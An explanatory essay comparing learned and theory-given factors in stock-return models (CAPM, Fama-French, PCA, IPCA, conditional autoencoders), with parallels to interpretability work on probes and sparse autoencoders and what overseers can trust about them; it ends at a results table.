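# When learned latent factors diverge from theory-given factors, which should overseers trust?

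## What are learned factors and theory-given factors, and what does it mean for them to diverge?

A factor is a variable that affects many outcomes at once. When the whole stock market falls, most shares fall with it, some more than others, so an analyst who knows the market's return for the month can account for much of what happened to the shares of thousands of companies. A factor model describes this shared movement statistically. Economists have built factor models of stock returns since the 1960s, and they get the factors in two ways. Experts specify a theory-given factor in advance, based on economic theory or an empirical account that their field has accepted. A statistical procedure or a neural network estimates a learned factor (or latent factor) from the data by finding whatever variable best accounts for the outcomes, and nobody decides beforehand what that variable should mean.

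The same split occurs in AI. A neural network that reads medical scans or flags bad loans computes internal variables that may not correspond to any concept radiologists or bankers use. An overseer (or auditor) is the person or body that decides whether and how far to rely on the system. When the network's variables differ from the experts' concepts, the overseer has to decide how much weight to give each. Finance offers a precedent because researchers have tested both kinds of factor on the same returns for decades, and new returns keep arriving to test them further.

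### The factor equation

The simplest factor model is one line:

r = βf + u

Here r is the list of returns on a set of assets in one month, each measured above the risk-free rate (roughly, the interest on short-term government bills), and f is the factor's value that month. Each asset has a loading, or beta (β), which measures how strongly its return responds to the factor, and u is the part of the returns that the factor doesn't explain. With several factors, f becomes a list and each asset has one loading per factor.

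Suppose three stocks have loadings of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on the market, and the market returns 2.0% in the first month and −1.4% in the second.

| Stock | β | Month 1: βf | Month 1: r | Month 1: u | Month 2: βf | Month 2: r | Month 2: u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −0.2 |

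One number per month, together with three fixed loadings, gets within half a percentage point of all six returns.

### Factors that experts choose in advance

The purest theory-given factor is the market factor of the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which William Sharpe and John Lintner published in 1964 and 1965. Fama and French (2004), in *The Capital Asset Pricing Model*, lay out the reasoning. Assume that investors care only about the average and the variance of their return over one period, that they agree on the odds, and that they can all borrow and lend at the same risk-free rate. Every investor then wants the same mix of risky assets and varies only the amount to put into it. Since somebody has to own every asset, that common mix must be the market itself. The risk that counts in any one asset is therefore what it adds to the risk of the market, and beta measures this: the covariance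 of the asset's return with the market's, divided by the variance of the market's. The expected return on asset i follows:

E(Rᵢ) = R_f + βᵢ [E(R_M) − R_f]

Choosing this factor required no return data, and its predictions later fit the data poorly. Fama and French sorted US stocks by beta over 1928–2003 and found that the group with the lowest betas earned 11.1% a year where the CAPM predicted 8.3%, while the group with the highest earned 13.7% against a predicted 16.8%. The error was larger for stocks with a high book-to-market ratio (accounting value divided by market price). Over 1963–2003, the top tenth earned 16.7% a year, while the CAPM predicted 11.2%.

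The best-known fix adds two factors, size and value. Fama and French (1993), in *Common risk factors in the returns on stocks and bonds*, split stocks each June into small and big at the median size on the New York Stock Exchange. They separately split them into the bottom 30%, middle 40% and top 30% by book-to-market ratio. Combining the two splits gives six portfolios. The size factor is the average return of the three small portfolios minus that of the three big ones. The value factor is the average return of the two high-ratio portfolios minus that of the two low-ratio ones.

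*Multifactor Explanations of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Fama and French, 1996) reports how 25 portfolios load on these factors. Small stocks with the highest book-to-market ratios load 0.94 on the market, 1.23 on size and 0.63 on value, while big stocks with the lowest ratios load 0.96, −0.16 and −0.47. The market loadings are nearly the same, so it is the size and value loadings that distinguish the two groups. On average, the three factors accounted for 93% of the monthly variation in a portfolio's return. A formal test still rejected the hypothesis that they fully explain average returns, partly because the fit is so tight that even small errors are detectable.

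Calling the size and value factors "theory-given" is a bit generous, though. In 1993 Fama and French wrote that the underlying variables had "no special standing in asset-pricing theory", and they described their cut-off points as arbitrary (they also said that they had not searched over alternatives). Earlier researchers had noticed that small and high-ratio stocks earned more than the CAPM allowed, and the factors were built on that observation. In 2004 Fama and French called them "brute force constructs". The factors came with an economic explanation, that high-ratio firms are in distress and investors demand higher returns for bearing that risk, but the pattern was found first. The label is therefore a matter of degree. The market factor was derived from theory, while the size and value factors came from a search by people who then offered an interpretation, and all three are now standard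 in the field.

### Factors that a procedure estimates

A learned factor can be computed before anyone interprets it. The oldest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts each stock's average return from the table of returns and finds the weighted combination of stocks that varies most over time. This is the first factor. Each later factor is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier factors. The analyst decides when to stop, usually after a handful.

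PCA, run on the six returns above without the market's return or the loadings, gives weights of about 0.35 on A, 0.43 on B and 0.84 on C. Stock C gets the most weight because its returns vary most. This single factor reproduces every stock's deviation from its average exactly, but it would do so for any six returns. Each month is one point, and a straight line can always be drawn through two points, so the exact fit gives no information about month three.

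Neural networks can do the same job with fewer restrictions. An autoencoder compresses its inputs into a narrow layer and then reconstructs them from it, and the values in that layer serve as the factors. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2021) adapted this design to finance in *Autoencoder asset pricing models*. In their version, the conditional autoencoder, a stock's loadings depend on the firm's characteristics.

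### Scoring a factor model

The two-month example shows why researchers insist on out-of-sample tests, which score a model on data not used to fit or tune it. An analyst might estimate the factors on returns up to 1999, choose the number of factors by their performance from 2000 to 2004, and count only the results from 2005 onward. Factors that people found by searching need such tests just as much. Critics of the value factor argued that researchers fixate on variables that happen to track average returns in their sample, and Fama and French list this "data snooping" among the serious objections to their model.

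Total R², the first of three scores that recur, is the share of return variation that the model explains when given the factor's value for the same month. In the table, the squares of the six returns add up to 22.40 and the squares of the six leftovers to 0.46, so total R² is 1 − 0.46/22.40, or 98%. It measures how well the model describes returns rather than how well it predicts them, since nobody knows the market's return at the start of the month.

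Predictive R² scores forecasts made using only earlier information. Suppose an analyst knows beforehand only that the market earns 0.5% in an average month. The forecasts for A, B and C are then 0.25%, 0.5% and 0.75% in both months, the squared errors add up to 21.95, and predictive R² is 1 − 21.95/22.40, or 2%. The same model with the same loadings scores 98% on one measure and 2% on the other. Predictive R² falls below zero when the forecasts do worse than guessing zero return every time.

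The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility (the standard deviation of that return). From 1927 to 2003, by Fama and French's figures, the US market earned 8.3% a year above Treasury bills with a volatility of 21.0%, for a Sharpe ratio of about 0.40. The ratio was 0.25 for the size factor (3.6/14.6) and 0.35 for the value factor (5.0/14.2). Even 77 years of data leave these averages uncertain. The range within two standard errors of the market's 8.3% is 3.5% to 13.1%, so small differences in Sharpe ratio between two models deserve little weight unless the record is very long.

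### When the two kinds diverge

An analyst can compare a learned factor with a group of theory-given factors, such as market, size and value, by regressing the learned factor on the group. The learned factor diverges from the group when it lies well outside the group's span, which is the set of all weighted combinations of its factors, so that no combination comes close to reproducing it.

*Machine Learning and Factor-Based Portfolio Optimization* (Conlon, Cotter and Kynigakis, 2021) compares factors learned from 60 years of US stock data with well-known factors, including those in the five-factor version of the Fama-French model. Factors from PCA and its relatives were fairly close to the familiar ones, while factors from autoencoders were less closely related to them. The paper then uses each set to build portfolios with the lowest possible risk. The autoencoder was one of the two best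 methods, along with a form of PCA in which each factor draws on only a few of the original variables. So some of the least recognizable factors were among the most useful, at least for controlling risk in portfolios of individual stocks. When the assets were instead portfolios that other researchers had sorted by industry or book-to-market ratio, the methods that tended to do better used observed factors or learned from the returns to be explained as well as from the predictors.

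Researchers still test learned and theory-given factors against each other. *Selecting and Testing Asset Pricing Models* (2026) adds PCA factors to a list of observable candidates and then prunes the list step by step. The resulting set differs from the eight factors that survive when the PCA factors are left out. Which expert factors look necessary therefore depends partly on whether learned factors are among the candidates.

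### The same comparison inside an AI system

Feng, Polson and Xu (2019) point out in *Deep Learning in Characteristics-Sorted Factor Models* that a factor model already has the layout of a small neural network. Firm characteristics go in, factors form in the middle, and fitted returns come out. On this view, the Fama-French procedure is a "shallow" network with a hand-designed middle step, which a deep network would learn instead. In the Fama-French version, sorting on book-to-market ratio turns each firm's ratio into a 1 (buy), a 0 (ignore) or a −1 (sell short).

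In AI systems generally, the learned factors are a network's activations, the list of numbers it computes internally for each input. The theory-given factors are the experts' ontology, the set of concepts and relations they use to describe the domain. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) divide the concepts that matter for a task into known ones, for which people have labels, and unknown ones, for which they don't. A network's activations may carry both kinds, but a concept bottleneck model can use only the known ones, because it must predict through concepts that people have named and labelled.

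A single activation rarely corresponds to a single concept, so researchers have to separate the concepts before comparing them with an ontology. Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) writes as y ≈ Wz, where y is the activations, z is the underlying concepts, and W is the weights that mix them. This has the same form as the factor equation, with activations in place of returns and concepts in place of factors. But in finance, a few factors account for thousands of stocks. Researchers expect a network to represent far more concepts than it has activations, so infinitely many combinations of concepts fit the same activations, and no linear formula can undo the mixing.

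Researchers mainly use two tools to find factors in a model's activations. A probe is a simple model, often linear, that they train on labelled examples to read a chosen quantity out of the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It converts the activations a into a long list of features, s(a) = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then reconstructs the activations as s(a)D, where D is a learned dictionary with one row per feature. Researchers train the SAE to reconstruct the activations accurately with few active features, assuming that any one input involves only a few concepts. They then have to work out what each feature represents.

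The tools can give different results on the same network. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model of neutrino data predicted angular reconstruction error with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The information was therefore present in the network, but no single SAE feature passed the validation criteria for it. In another case, the SAE had separate features for clean and auxiliary activity, which PCA combined in its tenth component.

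An SAE's dictionary also cannot replace the experts' own set of concepts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes controlled changes to a text's meaning and finds that the set of active features does not change to match the difference people see. An auditor who finds no feature for an expert concept has therefore learned something about the SAE, but perhaps less about the network.

### What "trust" can mean

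Trusting a factor can mean relying on its forecasts, believing that it describes the world, or using it to supervise the system. An overseer may be right to trust a factor in one of these ways but not in another.

Relying on forecasts is the least demanding way to use factors, because the pattern only has to continue and nobody has to know why it exists. Fama and French wrote in 1993 that applications of their model "do not require that we have identified the true factors". In 2004 they acknowledged a limit to this. A company estimating the return investors will demand from it in future can ignore whether the value premium is a reward for risk or a result of investors' mistakes, but the estimate is worthless if the premium was a fluke of one sample.

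Justifying a belief about the world takes more than good forecasts. For example, either distress risk or investor overreaction could produce the high returns on value stocks, and economists who accepted the same numbers still disagreed about which was the cause.

Finance has long used factor models to oversee fund managers. The analyst subtracts what a fund's loadings would have earned anyway and credits the manager with the rest. Under the CAPM, a fund that mechanically holds small, high book-to-market or low-beta stocks tends to look skilled even when its manager isn't. This happens even though the CAPM's market factor is easy to interpret and has a theory behind it. A learned factor might correct the error but leave the analyst unable to explain the correction to the manager. For an AI system, an overseer who wants to raise an alarm whenever some internal feature becomes active has to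 know what the feature tracks, whether it will still track that when the inputs change, and whether the system's output depends on it. A high probe score on familiar data only partly answers the first question.

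## Can the mismatch be only a difference in how the same information is expressed?

Two sets of factors can carry exactly the same information even when the individual factors differ. A surveyor can describe a position by its distances north and east or by its distances along two diagonal roads, and can calculate either pair of numbers from the other. Part of the divergence between learned and theory-given factors may be of this kind. An overseer who overlooks this could reject a model for using strange factors that are only combinations of the familiar ones.

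### Rotation indeterminacy

In the factor equation r = βf + u, the factors appear only in the product βf. Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning any mixing of the factors that can be undone. Then

βf = (βA)(A⁻¹f)

because A and A⁻¹ cancel. The factors A⁻¹f, with loadings βA, give every asset the same fitted return in every month and leave the same u. Statisticians call this rotation indeterminacy, although A can stretch and skew the factors as well as rotate them.

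Suppose f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and define

g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

A stock with loadings of 1.0 on f₁ and 0.4 on f₂ has loadings of about 0.99 on g₁ and 0.42 on g₂. In a month when f₁ is 2% and f₂ is −1%, the original factors give a fitted return of 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6%. In the same month g₁ is 0.71% and g₂ is 2.12%, so g₁ and g₂ give the same fitted return, 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6%.

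A regression of either g₁ or g₂ on f₁ and f₂ together has an R² of 100%. An analyst who compares the factors one at a time may miss this and conclude that the learned factors only half match the theory, because each learned factor has a correlation of only 0.71 in absolute value with each original (1/√2, negative for g₂ and f₂).

The usual scores are the same for both pairs of factors. Total R² depends only on βf, and predictive R² depends on the loadings times the expected factor values. A cancels in both products. An investor can also build the same portfolios from either pair, so the best attainable Sharpe ratio is the same. PCA gives a definite answer only because it requires factors to be uncorrelated and ordered by the variance they explain, which economic theory doesn't require. If two factors explain equal amounts of variance, even these conventions don't determine the rotation, and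 the resulting pair depends on sampling noise.

It follows that if two models score differently on the same new data, they differ by more than a rotation.

### Comparing spans before factors

An auditor should compare the spans of the two groups before comparing individual factors. This requires regressing each group's factors on the other group, because the two directions can give different answers. If a learned group contains the market factor plus ten factors unrelated to any theory-given one, that group explains the market factor perfectly, but the market factor explains little of the other ten.

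Canonical correlation analysis compares the two groups all at once. It finds the pair of weighted combinations, one from each group, that correlate most highly, then repeats the search among combinations uncorrelated with those already found. In the example above, both canonical correlations are 1. If g₂ were unrelated noise and g₁ were unchanged, the correlations would be 1 and 0, meaning that the groups share one dimension out of two.

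Both methods exaggerate the overlap when there are many factors and few observations. A regression on 50 unrelated factors over 60 months explains about 85% of the variance in any series by chance (50/59). The auditor should therefore estimate the regression on some months and test it on others.

When the spans match, the regression coefficients translate one set of factors into the other. A forecaster doesn't need this translation, but an auditor who wants an alarm on f₁ does, because changes in f₂ could also set off an alarm on g₁.

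### The linear autoencoder

A neural network can have the same freedom. Gu (2021), in *Machine Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, a dissertation that includes the autoencoder work with Kelly and Xiu, analyzes an autoencoder with one hidden layer of K neurons and no nonlinear function. Its encoder (the compressing step) and its decoder (the reconstructing step) are each a single matrix, and training minimizes the squared reconstruction error. Let P hold the loadings that PCA finds for its first K components. The best decoder is then PA, where A is any invertible K×K matrix. The matching encoder is A⁻¹P′ (P′ is P with rows and columns swapped), so apart from constant terms the reconstruction is

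PA · A⁻¹P′r = PP′r

and A has dropped out. Two training runs can end at different values of A, with factors that look unrelated, and have exactly the same error. The link to PCA is an old result: DeLise, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning*, cite several earlier proofs that linear autoencoders recover the same subspaces. So the fact that a neural network produced a factor is no evidence that the factor contains anything new.

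The conditional autoencoder has nonlinear loadings, but Gu and coauthors deliberately kept the factors linear, so that each one is a portfolio of individual stocks and an analyst can regress it on other portfolios. The model still multiplies loadings by factors, so it does not determine A. But for the reason given above, A can't explain why the model outperforms the Fama-French model in out-of-sample tests.

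### What the regressions on Fama-French factors found

Conlon and colleagues measured the mismatch directly. They learned five factors with each of several methods and regressed each learned factor on the five Fama-French factors (market, size, value, profitability and investment). They did this in 438 overlapping windows of 240 months and averaged the adjusted R², which corrects for the number of regressors. Partial least squares (PLS) resembles PCA but also uses the returns to be explained when it builds its factors. Sparse PCA, which did well in their portfolio tests, builds each factor from only a few variables.

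| Method | Best-explained factors | Other factors |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 34–36% (first and third) | 8–15% |
| Sparse PCA | about 33% (first), 27% (third) | 14–22% |
| PLS | almost 50% (first) | 13–23% |
| Autoencoders | none stands out | 18–25% (all five) |

PCA's first component is linked mainly to the market and its third to value. The autoencoder factors have no strong link to any one Fama-French factor, and Conlon and colleagues conclude that the Fama-French model can't adequately explain them.

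That conclusion is fair, but it applies to PCA nearly as much. Taking the middle of each range, PCA's five factors have an average R² of about 21%, which is also about the middle of the autoencoder range. For uncorrelated factors scaled to equal variance, a rotation leaves the average R² unchanged and changes only how it is spread across the factors. An analyst could therefore rotate PCA's five factors until each had an R² of about 21%, and they would look just as unfamiliar as the autoencoder's. Rotation alone could explain the contrast between the two methods, but this doesn't prove that it does, because autoencoder factors can be correlated with one another, and two groups of factors with the same average overlap may overlap on different things.

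Rotation can't explain why all the figures are so low. A regression on all five Fama-French factors allows for every weighted combination of them, so learned factors with the same span would each score 100%, however they were mixed. Nearly 80% of the variation in the learned factors lies outside the Fama-French span. Some of that is probably because Conlon and colleagues replaced each stock's return with its rank among the stocks that month before learning the factors. The average rank is the same in a boom and in a crash, so this removes the market's overall rise or fall from the inputs.

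The test can also miss some relationships. If a learned factor were the square of the market's return, the market would determine it completely, but a linear regression would find almost nothing as long as gains and losses were roughly symmetric. Regressing the learned factors on the theory-given ones also doesn't show whether the five learned factors could jointly reproduce, say, the value factor.

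The autoencoders' t-statistics (coefficients divided by their standard errors) are also weaker evidence than they seem. They clustered around zero across the windows, and most were too small to be significant. But the network is trained from scratch in each window, so "factor 1" may be a different factor, or have the opposite sign, from one window to the next. PCA has at least the sign problem. The t-statistic of its third component on value ranged from about −11 to 11, which looks more like a strong link whose sign keeps flipping than a weak link.

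### Why nonlinear models make it worse

Many researchers hoped that neural networks would find the true causes of variation in data without being told what to look for. In a disentangled representation, each internal variable follows one such cause, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible without inductive biases (built-in assumptions) about both the model and the data.

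The argument extends the rotation example. Suppose the true causes are independent. We can stretch each one until it follows a normal distribution, rotate the results, and then undo the stretching. The new variables are also independent and have the same distributions as the originals, but each depends on several of the true causes. A network can generate exactly the same data from either set, so we can't tell the two sets apart however much data we have.

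In a linear model, the factors can only be mixed by a single matrix. If they are independent and at most one is normally distributed, independent component analysis can recover them up to order, sign and scale. When the mixing is nonlinear, independence alone is not enough to recover the factors. Comparing spans is also less conclusive, because the new variables need not be weighted sums of the old ones.

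Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that there seemed to be no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The standard measures of disentanglement didn't always agree with one another. Models that were more disentangled didn't clearly need fewer examples to learn later tasks, so the practical benefit of disentanglement is also in doubt.

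Extra assumptions or data, such as labels for some examples or knowledge that a certain input affects only one of the causes, can restore identification. Theory-given factors avoid the problem because someone chose the axes beforehand. That choice fixes what the factors mean, but they may still be the wrong ones.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

SAEs use sparsity as the extra assumption. If only f₁ is active on some input, describing that input takes one feature in the original coordinates but two, g₁ and g₂, in the rotated ones. Training that rewards few active features should therefore favour the original axes.

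Whether this works depends on the data. If two features always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give four conditions under which different runs should nearly agree:

- The SAE reconstructs the activations accurately.
- The data cover the possible activations densely.
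- Concepts that occur together point in sufficiently different directions.
- Concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

They also prove that without such conditions, some perfectly stable dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders to mark different features as active on the same input.

The direct test is to train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the activations of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had about 32,000 features and received the same data in the same order, differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. An algorithm paired each feature with a unique counterpart in the other SAE. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both led to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means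 the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This threshold isn't very strict, since the half-and-half mixtures in the example above would just pass at 0.71. Even so, only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

More runs helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor who trains only one SAE can therefore find a convincing feature that another run would lack, and miss equally convincing features that another run would find.

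Later figures vary widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, puts the share of features that persist across seeds at often less than 50%. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports only 1.1% to 3.9%, counting pairs in which each feature is the other's nearest neighbour. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. These figures come from different models, dictionary sizes and amounts of training, so they don't conflict, but none of them measures the stability of SAEs in general.

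The type of SAE also affects how many features reappear across runs, and in one comparison the more reproducible type was less accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs. In a ReLU SAE with about 62 active features per input, 81% of features were stable, against 52% in a TopK SAE, which keeps only the 64 most active features for each input. But the ReLU SAE captured 83% of the activations' variance, against 89% for the TopK SAE.

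Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared across training runs, but the subspace they jointly span did. To test whether rotation could produce this pattern, they built artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in the same two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of axes describe the plane about equally well, so each run can learn a different set. This suggests that rotation could explain unstable features in real models, but it doesn't prove that it explains all of them. Unstable features also mattered less individually. Deleting four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction much less than deleting stable ones.

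Features become more stable with more training, but good reconstruction is a poor sign that they have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (word pieces). For the model Gemma-2-2B, one type of SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the full-data version in reconstruction, but only 2% of features matched strictly. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features in the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues almost never recurred.

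Two runs can also learn similar dictionaries and still disagree about which features are active on a given input, which is what an auditor reads. On Pythia 160M, Nelson and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between matched dictionary entries, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 40%. Allowing features to take negative values raised the overlap to 63%. A more powerful encoder made runs agree almost perfectly on one artificial dataset whose true features were random directions. On the real activations, the version with that encoder had an overlap of only 38%, so success on artificial data doesn't guarantee success on a real model.

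In practice, an auditor can train several SAEs and rely on individual features only if they recur. Where they don't, it may be better to monitor the subspace. Repeated training takes a lot of compute, but Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six easily computed statistics from a single run predict which features are stable in TopK SAEs. The best predictor is how crowded a feature's surroundings are, with features in dense regions more likely to recur.

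### Does agreement between models show that a factor is in the world?

If independent models agreed on a factor, that might seem to show that the factor belongs to the world and not to the method. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes a similar idea on a larger scale, that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The evidence came from scores measuring whether, when a vision model places two photos close together, a language model also places their captions close together. These scores rose as the language models became more capable.

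Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this rise comes from the size of the models. One cause is width, the number of activations per item. For two completely unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ activations, scaled to unit variance and measured on n items, the expected total of the squared covariances between them is

d₁d₂/(n − 1)

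and not zero. Chance similarity therefore grows with width unless the sample grows too. Following the MIT protocol, Gröger, Wen and Brbić used 1,024 image-caption pairs, and some models had eight times as many activations as that. Depth adds to the problem, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304.

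They correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions so they no longer match the photos, and recomputing the whole score each time, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, a raw score s is calibrated to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

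Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities among items. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours, which has a chance level of about 1% (10/1,023) regardless of width. The models agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues note that they found a lack of evidence for global convergence, which doesn't prove that it doesn't happen.

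The remaining agreement is real, but it doesn't identify factors. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change the distances between them, so each one keeps the same neighbours. Two models could therefore agree perfectly on neighbours without sharing any individual axis, which is the same problem as in A.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the models have a common source of error. Two analysts who run PCA on the same returns will get the same factor whether or not it means anything. Paulo and Belrose mention a less obvious case, in which other researchers matched features across layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Every SAE in the collection later turned out to have the same starting seed, which probably produced some of the agreement. Language and vision models also share a great deal, including photos people chose to take and captions people chose to write,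 so agreement between them may reflect human habits of description as much as the objects.

Agreement across seeds does rule out some mistakes. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic tools still produced high-scoring explanations for the SAEs' features, but very few of those features recurred from run to run.

Even if a factor recurs in every model, its meaning can be unclear. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that this doesn't require a Platonic reality behind them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature is active for dogs and also, at dusk, for foxes. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or fox at dusk" and always be right. Both readings fit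 the same correlations, and finding the same feature in a second model doesn't settle which is right. The same paper suggests looking at what the representation does in a task. For example, if the system uses the feature to decide when to call a dog catcher, then activating for foxes is an error.

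## Do learned factors predict better on data they have not seen?

In the main tests on US stocks, models with learned factors forecast later returns better than the Fama-French factors, and rotation can't explain the difference. But unlike Fama-French, the better models have loadings that change as companies change, and several also build in an economic condition that returns must satisfy. Both differences probably account for part of the gain, so not all of it is evidence for learned factors.

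### Loadings that follow the company

PCA gives each stock one set of loadings for the whole sample. This poorly describes a company that starts out small and volatile and ends up among the largest in the market. PCA also can't estimate loadings for a newly listed company, because it has no past returns.

Kelly, Pruitt and Su (2019), in *Characteristics Are Covariances*, introduced instrumented principal component analysis (IPCA) to deal with this. In IPCA, a stock's loadings depend on its characteristics, such as its size, recent returns and volatility:

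rᵢₜ = βᵢₜ′fₜ + uᵢₜ, with βᵢₜ = Γ′zᵢₜ

Here zᵢₜ lists the characteristics of stock i that investors know before month t, and Γ is a table of weights shared by all stocks and months. The factors fₜ are still latent, so the procedure has to estimate both Γ and the factors. It starts with a guess at Γ, which determines every loading, and estimates each month's factors by regressing that month's returns on the loadings across stocks. It then uses those factors in a single regression on all the data to get a better Γ. The procedure repeats these two steps until neither Γ nor the factors change.

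Suppose there is one factor and two characteristics, volatility and size, each measured as a rank between −1 and 1. The estimated loading is 0.8 + 0.5 × volatility − 0.3 × size. A company with a volatility rank of 0.6 and a size rank of −0.8 has a loading of 1.34. If it grows to a size rank of 0.4 and its volatility rank falls to −0.2, its loading drops to 0.58 without anyone re-estimating the model.

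IPCA also estimates far fewer parameters than PCA. With three factors and 30,000 stocks, PCA has to estimate 90,000 loadings, while IPCA with 94 characteristics has to estimate the 282 entries of Γ.

### The conditional autoencoder

IPCA's formula is linear, so a change in size has the same effect on the loading of a calm stock as on that of a volatile one. Gu, Kelly and Xiu saw no good theoretical reason for this, since most leading theories of asset prices predict nonlinear relationships. Their conditional autoencoder keeps IPCA's first equation and replaces the second with a neural network. With one hidden layer, the loadings are

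βᵢₜ = b₂ + W₂ ReLU(b₁ + W₁zᵢₜ)

where training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. One unit of the hidden layer might compute ReLU(volatility − size − 0.5). For a stock with a volatility rank of 0.6, this falls from 0.9 to zero as the size rank rises from −0.8 to 0.4. For a stock with a volatility rank of −0.6, it is zero at both sizes. The network can therefore make size matter for volatile stocks only, which IPCA can't do unless somebody adds the product of the two characteristics by hand.

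The other half of the model produces the factors. A network that took every stock's return as an input would need weights for some 30,000 stocks, and the data cover only about 720 months. Gu and colleagues therefore first collapse each month's returns into 95 portfolios:

xₜ = (Z′Z)⁻¹Z′rₜ

Z is the table of all stocks' characteristics at the start of the month. Each of the first 94 portfolios resembles a bet on stocks that rank high on one characteristic and against those that rank low, and the 95th is an equal-weighted market portfolio. The factors are weighted sums of the 95 portfolio returns, and multiplying them by the loadings gives each stock's fitted return.

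The network builds on earlier finance research. Finance researchers proposed the 94 characteristics, including size and book-to-market ratio, and the portfolios in xₜ closely resemble the Fama-French factors. The network learns how to combine these portfolios and how a company's exposure depends on its characteristics.

### How the test worked

Gu and colleagues used monthly returns on US stocks from March 1957 to December 2016, covering nearly 30,000 stocks in all and over 6,200 in an average month. They assumed that quarterly accounting figures became available after four months and annual figures after six, to avoid giving the model information that investors lacked at the time. Every month, they converted each characteristic to a rank between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of extreme values, and replaced missing values with that month's median.

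They split the 60 years in order. They trained the models on 1957–1974, used 1975–1986 for validation (choosing settings such as the strength of the penalty described below), and tested on 1987–2016. Once a year they refitted the models, adding a year to the training data and moving the validation window forward.

A network with two hidden layers and three factors has about 3,600 weights and constants in its loading half alone, so it could easily fit noise. Gu and colleagues used three main methods of regularization, meaning restrictions that worsen the fit to the training data in the hope of improving it elsewhere:

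- A penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, λΣ|θⱼ|, pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
- Early stopping ends training when errors on the validation data start to rise.
- An ensemble averages the predictions of networks that start from different random seeds, for example ten of them.

The ensemble averages predictions and not factors, because rotation can make "factor 1" a different mixture in each network.

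### What the three-factor models scored

The table covers 1987–2016, and each model has three factors. To calculate the Sharpe ratios, Gu and colleagues ranked stocks by forecast every month, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth. An equal-weighted portfolio puts the same amount into each stock, while a value-weighted one invests in proportion to companies' market value, so it depends much less on tiny firms.

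| Model | Loadings | Total R² | Predictive R² | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fama-French | fixed | 3.4% | below 0 | −0.40 | −0.69 |
| PCA | fixed | 5.0% | below 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| IPCA | linear in characteristics | 13.3% | 0.23% | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| Conditional autoencoder | network of characteristics | 12.6% | 0.50% | 2.16 | 0.92 |

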